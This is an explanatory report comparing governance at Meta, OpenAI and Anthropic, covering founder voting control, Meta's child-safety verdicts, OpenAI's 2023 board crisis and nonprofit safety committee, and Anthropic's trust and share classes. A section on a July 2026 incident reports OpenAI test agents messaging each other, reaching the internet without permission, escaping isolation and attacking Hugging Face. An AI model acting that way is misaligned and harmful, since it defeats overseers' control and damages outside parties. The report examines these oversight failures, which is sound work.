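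The other shareholders wanted more power over Meta, but most did not use the votes they had to press for protecting users. The child safety proposal asked only for a report on whether linking executives' pay to child safety was feasible. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, had supported it by pointing to lawsuits and other risks to the company itself. Some investors who voted against the proposal may care about children's safety but think that directors should design executives' pay. Even so, the vote is some evidence against McRitchie's argument that diversified shareholders would want Meta to do less harm. Equal voting would have given these investors control of the company, but there is little sign that they would have run it very differently for the public's sake.

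### Choices between engagement and safety

Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so it usually makes more money when people spend more time on its platforms. Much of the evidence about how it has balanced revenue against users' safety comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 and others that lawyers have obtained since. People often dispute what the documents prove.

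In the best-known example, McRitchie's complaint cited internal reports that heavier use of Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, and alleged that Meta did nothing because young users were vital to its revenue. Laster did not decide whether this was true. Meta had said in 2021 that the figure came from girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues the survey covered, more struggling teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. A survey of this kind can't establish what caused the girls' distress, but this one gave Meta a reason to investigate.

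Facebook's change to its feed in January 2018 is harder to interpret. Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family, and warned that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result. The share price fell by more than 4% the next day. The decision looks like the public-spirited restraint that founder control is supposed to make possible, but McRitchie complained about the same change and alleged that Meta had made it to revive engagement. Zuckerberg may still have sincerely hoped to improve users' wellbeing.

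Zuckerberg testified about such choices in two cases over harm to young users that reached juries in 2026. In a deposition for a New Mexico trial, he conceded that Meta had once set goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on its platform, but said it had focused on other measures since about 2017 (Fortune, 2026). At a trial in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer produced later "milestones" that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes a person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's reading of them, according to the Daily Journal. The lawyer also produced a 2018 document containing the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). Meta's rules do not allow children under 13 on Instagram.

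The clearest example of a decision by Zuckerberg himself came when he lifted Meta's temporary ban on some of Instagram's cosmetic filters, which alter a user's face in photographs. The plaintiff's lawyer said that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns. According to Education Week (2026), Zuckerberg testified that there was too little evidence of harm and that he had a "high bar" for limiting what people can express. A person who cared only about the public could hold that view, since a ban takes something away from users who enjoy the filters. But Zuckerberg also stood to gain from a popular product, and nobody inside the company could overrule him.

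Meta's defenders can reply that safety is good business. According to testimony quoted by WYSU (2026), people who don't feel safe in a community eventually leave it. That gives Meta a good reason to remove fraud and harassment, which drive users away, but a weaker reason to prevent compulsive use, because the people it harms keep using the product.

### What the juries found

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and the platforms' effects on children's mental health (Associated Press, 2026). The jury imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing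 Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts her damages at $6 million. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026), and it has appealed.

In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he likened the platforms to factories, with the psychological harm to children as their pollution. Laster made the same comparison when he explained externalities, but Biedscheid could act on it because he was applying a law that protects the public rather than shareholders. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

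Later that month Meta settled with nearly every other state. The settlement is not a finding against Meta, which denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American (2026) reported. Under the main agreement, Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The full amount is about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Rossini (2026) describes its size similarly in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*.

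The settlement's restrictions on Meta may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists, for users under 18, a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift and a ban on cosmetic procedure filters. An independent auditor would check compliance and could take concerns to the states. If a court approves the terms, Zuckerberg will no longer decide, by his own high bar, whether teenagers can use those filters.

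In a separate case in October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty. The judge found that Facebook had intentionally deceived people about who controlled their data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta called the case an attempt to tax speech and said it expected to win on appeal.

These verdicts concern what Meta did and do not establish that founder control caused it. A company with scattered shareholders might have made the same choices, or worse ones under pressure from the stock market. Comparing Meta with the other defendants helps little, because the founders of Snap and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also hold most of the votes. Founder control left the courts and the states as the only bodies that could overrule Zuckerberg, and they acted years after the documents became public.

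### What research on founder control has found

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is about the share that will give Anthropic's founders 50.1% of most votes. It reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who records the share structures of companies that go public in the United States. In 2025, 41% of companies going public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also compared technology companies' share prices with those of similar companies for three years after they went public. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten the comparison group by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class have trailed it by 2.4.

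Ritter's figures count against the claim that dual-class shares are usually bad for investors, but they don't show that founder control caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they can demand extra votes that other founders could not get. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays for decades.

Studies that follow companies for longer are less favourable. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2018) matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and compared their market value relative to their assets. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but on average the advantage disappeared within about a decade. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely (2019) found that young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as their single-class counterparts, but that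 older ones had lower margins, less innovation and less productive workers.

Similar results hold for founders who stay on as chief executive, however many votes they hold. Bradley Hendricks, Travis Howell and Christopher Bingham (2021) studied more than 2,000 listed companies. Those led by a founder were worth about 10% more than others when they went public, but the difference disappeared about three years later and then turned negative. A likely explanation is that a founder's knowledge of the original product matters most at the beginning. These are averages, and some founders remain exceptional for much longer.

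Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's special talents tend to fade as markets change, while the costs of control tend to grow as the founder sells shares and bears less of any loss. Founders have little reason to give up control when this happens. Suppose equal voting would raise Meta's market value of $1.8 trillion by 5%, or $90 billion. Zuckerberg would gain about $12 billion, so he would keep control if it was worth more than that to him, even though shareholders as a group would be poorer. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that founders' extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Meta went public in 2012, so under a ten-year limit Zuckerberg would have needed their consent in 2022 to keep his extra votes.

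Shareholders' returns are a poor guide to how founder control affects everyone else. Researchers who study returns will record a success if a founder increases profit by exposing teenagers to harm that the company never pays for, and a failure if a founder gives up profit to prevent a disaster. Giving the votes back to investors after ten years might make a company more valuable and more willing to harm outsiders.

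Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) measured harm to the public, but they compared listed and private companies rather than types of shares. They found that independent private companies in the United States were less likely to pollute, and to incur penalties for it, than similar listed ones. This fits the view that owners behave better when they are free from stock market pressure. But among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership polluted less, which suggests that oversight helps too. Neither result applies directly to a listed company whose founder is free from both the market's pressure and its oversight.

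### Delaware's 2025 law on controlling shareholders

Delaware law restrains a controlling shareholder who does business with the company or takes a benefit that other shareholders do not share. Courts used to require the controller to prove that such a deal was entirely fair, unless an independent committee of directors and the other shareholders, by majority vote, had both approved it. In 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the business judgment rule protected such a deal only if it had both approvals.

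Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule in March 2025, after Tesla left the state and while news reports said Meta was considering a move to Texas. Either approval is now enough for most deals, although a controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders still needs both. Controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for carelessness in that role, and courts must give more weight to a stock exchange's standards when deciding whether a director is independent. Meta was still a Delaware company in May 2026.

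A dispute at Meta suggests how much this could matter. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed issuing non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give most of his shares to philanthropic causes without losing control. A committee of directors negotiated the terms. Shareholders sued and alleged in court filings that one committee member, Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Under the 2025 law, approval by an independent committee would have protected the plan, and shareholders would have found it harder to show that the committee was not independent.

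The law has less effect on decisions about users' safety. When Zuckerberg lifts a ban on filters, he makes no deal with Meta, and any profit goes to all shareholders in proportion to their shares. Courts applied the business judgment rule to such decisions before 2025 and still do.

However, the legislature also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect a company's records, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. In 2019 a Delaware judge had allowed Facebook's shareholders to see more than that, including some emails, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested users' data. The shareholders then sued Zuckerberg and other directors for failing to protect users' privacy, and the case settled for $190 million in 2025. Because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the settlement benefited the company rather than the people whose data Cambridge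 Analytica had taken.

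## OpenAI: a nonprofit board in charge of a business

OpenAI began with a board that owed its duty to a public mission and that no shareholder could elect. The board could dismiss the chief executive, a power nobody inside Meta has over Mark Zuckerberg, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later, Altman was returning and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. OpenAI has since restructured on terms that two states demanded, and a committee of its nonprofit can now stop the release of a model.

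### A charity that needed billions

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders believed a public charity would be "the most effective vehicle" for the mission. As a charity, OpenAI had no shareholders, and its donors received no votes and no return. Its directors chose their own successors and had to serve the mission. If they betrayed it, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could take them to court.

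The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI has said it received little more than $130 million in donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, and few donors give that much.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a business under the nonprofit that could pay investors and employees a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Any profit above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap made no difference to an ordinary success, but it made extreme gambles less appealing. A 1% chance of a thousandfold return is worth ten times the stake to an investor without a cap, but only the stake itself to one whose return is capped at a hundredfold.

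Investors had almost no formal power over this business. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and the mission came before profit. Investors were advised in the operating agreement to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's earlier commitment that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", which meant the board could have refused to sell them, however valuable they might be.

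But OpenAI depended on people its board did not control. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. The employees knew how to build the models, and many of them held stakes in the profits.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Two were Altman and Brockman, who was OpenAI's president. The others were Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples and told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement.

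Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, with jobs for colleagues who followed them. Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared, because "we are below them, above them, around them." More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably fall through if the company collapsed.

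According to the letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a reasonable statement of their legal position, though many people found it shocking. The directors' duty was to humanity rather than to the business, so they could close the business if it did more harm than good, much as a charity's trustees can close a hospital that has become unsafe.

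The directors gave in on 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why the board acted

Toner gave a fuller explanation in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. OpenAI had said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and brought him no financial benefit.

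The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The review found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner's account is compatible with this finding, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety has a problem even if no particular product alarms it.

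Sutskever gave his account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the decision.

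### Two explanations of the defeat

One explanation is that the directors failed the mission through poor judgment. They dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, without a full investigation, a public explanation or a lasting successor, and without finding out what Microsoft would do. They could have commissioned an outside review, or limited his powers during one. Instead, they left him in a stronger position, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

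Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, better preparation would not have saved the board. It had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but little of the company would have remained if the staff had left for Microsoft.

The best evidence for this second explanation is that Sutskever and Murati both signed the employees' letter. They knew more than almost anyone about the case against Altman, and they still preferred his return to the company's collapse. Publishing the memo on the first day might have won over some employees, but they would still have faced the same choice. The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly, but not why a well-funded competitor could offer to hire nearly the whole company.

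The crisis was a more direct test of whether the board could dismiss the chief executive than of whether it could stop a dangerous product. Employees who threaten to resign over the loss of a leader might accept a three-month delay to a model, especially if the board can point to failed safety tests. A board may therefore find it easier to delay a release than to dismiss the chief executive.

### How the states kept the nonprofit in control

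Investors continued to press for a more conventional company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investment company SoftBank later agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business and for the nonprofit to become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The Delaware Department of Justice had begun a review in October 2024 and hired its own financial adviser. After pressure from Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring in October 2025.

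The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board had failed partly because investors needed something from them. OpenAI wanted both states to agree not to challenge the restructuring, and billions of dollars depended on that agreement. The 2023 board had nothing to offer the staff or Microsoft that they could not get without it.

| Stage | Who chose the directors | Whom the directors had to serve | What investors could do |
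|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The existing directors | The mission | There were no investors |
| Capped-profit business, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors, who controlled the business | The mission first | Earn a limited return or refuse further money |
| PBC, October 2025 | The nonprofit's directors | The mission alone on safety and security, and a balance of interests otherwise | Earn an unlimited return and remove some directors |

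The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to sell the business or, with limited exceptions, to create other shares that can vote for directors.

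Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but *Not For Private Gain* reports that shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the company after the restructuring. If its ordinary shares count in that vote and it opposes a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. So investors would find it hard to take over the board by voting, though the possibility of removal could still make directors more careful not to offend them.

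The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up control by surrendering the Class N shares, and the agreement's main protections last only while the Foundation holds them. As with a change of mission, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which gives the state time to object. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

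### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation exercises its most direct power over safety through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In the release example, the committee could hold the product back after the executives and the PBC's board had both approved it. The agreement also requires a contract, which is not public, that gives the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security.

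OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that August. Altman left in September, and Kolter became chair. Under the agreement, the chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, discusses making such a committee mandatory at AI start-ups.

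Kolter testified about the committee's work when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted its requests.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit can affect a commercial decision. But Kolter's testimony does not reveal which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. The lack of resistance may mean the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays cost it little. If a delay threatened billions of dollars in revenue, the committee would face pressure closer to what the board faced in 2023.

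OpenAI also canceled a release on safety grounds in September 2026. The company said a new version of its Astra model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its authorization, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Executives can make such a decision without the committee, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than Kolter's testimony.

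### The same people on both boards

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation's directors could dismiss the PBC's directors, but that largely meant dismissing themselves. The nine who sat on both boards had to serve the mission as Foundation directors, but as PBC directors they had to weigh it against shareholders' returns in every decision outside safety and security.

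Overlapping boards let the Foundation's directors see the business's plans and accounts firsthand, whereas Toner complained that the old board had depended on what Altman chose to tell it. They also reduce the risk that two separate boards would quarrel often enough to stop the company working. But both advantages would remain if several more directors sat only on the Foundation's board and attended PBC meetings as observers, as Kolter does.

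The two states required a second director of this kind within a year. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit research centre and then advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

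For a director of an AI company, Christiano is unusually frank about the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of people permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he owned no OpenAI equity, so he doesn't profit from a low estimate. In the comments, critics objected that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he had signed its standard non-disparagement agreement, and that he had not mentioned this publicly. At least one of them found his explanation reasonable. He advised outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

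His appointment left two of eleven Foundation directors outside the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum. It also objects to directors' business interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

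Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors it examined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests affect that independence. Only Altman fails the narrow test of not working for OpenAI. But a director who owns one of OpenAI's suppliers or customers may hesitate to stop a release that their own business is waiting for.

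### A charity whose wealth depends on the company

Even a director with no outside interests has a financial reason to favour growth, because the Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that these holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States.

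If a release added $10 billion to OpenAI's value, a foundation with 26% of the shares would gain $2.6 billion, which it could spend on curing diseases. Even under the exclusive safety clause, a director could count that money as serving the mission. Not For Private Gain was particularly worried by the Foundation's right to extra shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group warned that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

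The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, less than 0.03% of the value of its holdings. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Quick grants could do a lot of good, but they don't help the Foundation control the business. At the 2026 trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the Foundation does not run a laboratory. Not For Private Gain took the remark as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer see the Foundation as an overseer.

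The group's larger complaint was about staff. In September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the PBC. The safety committee consisted of part-time directors. The agreement gives the Foundation a strong remedy. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff, research and computing that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. But that board would have to demand these resources, and almost all of its members are also directors of the PBC.

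### What the July 2026 incident revealed about oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Not For Private Gain recounts that in late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".

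The agents' activity then caused an outage in early July. The security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The agents soon escaped again. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI says it discovered the activity through an internal alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

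The committee's power to block a release could not have prevented this attack, because the model behind it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. The committee also has authority over safety during development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring. But it would have needed to know that the tests were going wrong. That information had not reached the company's own security leaders, so it was unlikely to reach a committee of part-time directors.

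OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation and briefed its members regularly on new controls. It also published a technical report and let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own findings. These reports gave the public far more information than most companies provide after a security failure. But OpenAI has not said what the committee knew before July. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose this and whether the committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

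The group also criticised the written rules the committee would have to apply. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models in internal use, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the PBC or the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with Californian and European law. The company can face fines in California for breaking this newer policy, which is weaker and mostly covers models released to outsiders. The July model would mostly have fallen under the older policy.

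California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

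No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, they suggest that the company had the right safety duties on paper but had not built the means to carry them out. Even with directors loyal to humanity and a veto over releases, a company still needs a reliable way for an engineer's warning to reach someone with the authority to stop a test.

### The missing report and the planned share sale

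OpenAI's first public report on its progress towards the mission was due in late October 2026 but does not appear to have come out by early December. The agreement sets few requirements for the report's contents. Before the deadline, Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain when the committee had used its powers and what staff it had. The state can ask such questions in meetings whose contents are not public. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

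A share sale could test the arrangement again, because new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company and therefore its ability to block the removal of directors. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A funding round in March 2026 may already have cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%. If so, removing directors would take about 86% of other investors' votes, down from about 90%.

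The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on that percentage. It will survive a share sale as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares and their rights stay the same. Investors may press for changes to those rights, as they pressed for the 2025 restructuring. Nine of the people who would decide the Foundation's response also sit on the board of the company selling the shares. The Economic Security Project, part of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, has asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement before any sale and examine whether the Foundation is independent enough.

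## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors, and founders who hold the votes

OpenAI is still preparing to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic completed its sale on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers have a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say in who runs it. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

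### The trust and the people on it

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors, so that shareholders could not replace those directors for protecting the public. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, describing it as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members" and saying that the trust's power would grow until it chose a majority of the board. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees do not gain financially if a risky release raises the company's share price.

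The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect new members. Each serves a one-year term, which makes it easy to replace a poor trustee. But a trustee who alone opposes the company can also lose the seat within a year if the others want to avoid a fight. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

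Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust and is the only one of the first five trustees still on it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed for its share sale in October.

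Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, who did, left the trust in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the share sale documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can choose good directors without testing models themselves, but they also need to recognise when those directors are accepting too much risk, and for that they depend on information from Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators.

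The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot block a model or give orders to an executive, because the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under the certificate in force before the sale, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask the directors it had elected to stop the transfer.

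This power does little if the trust leaves seats empty. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. That left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For at least four months, then, the trust's directors could not have won a vote against the other three.

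### What each class of share does

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed the day before it set the price, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
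| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A holders have, however many new shares Anthropic issues. With it, the founders decide shareholder proposals and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the sale, preferred investors elected one of those three, Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected the other two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. The founders therefore gained control of a seat that investors used to fill.

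Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough shares. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the sale price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company now and would own about 2% after keeping that pledge. If they then supported a safety decision that reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, they would bear about $2 billion of the loss and other owners would bear $98 billion. Giving away the shares would also reduce the founders' portion of any losses caused by their mistakes.

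A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes. If there is no majority, the votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders supported a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass, so investors would in effect have decided the matter. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains, but six could split three to three.

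The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full voting power, so if only three founders were left, two of them could control a majority of the general votes. Once the share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups that face election in different years, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL. An investor who won every available vote would need up to three years to replace the directors elected by Class A holders, and could not replace the four chosen by the trust.

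Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. Their Class N shares give them a large financial interest but no ordinary vote. The shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the sale price, into its Public Benefit Fund.

The employees' Class E shares matter only in unusual disputes. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, apparently including the future of the trust.

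### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust. The required majority would rise as the company gained experience and its technology grew more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, so critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors strongly disliked.

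The certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 did not settle those doubts. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops found nothing in it that would let shareholders act alone, and inferred that any such power must come from the agreement that governs the trust. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which could limit the trust's choice of directors, was public in early October.

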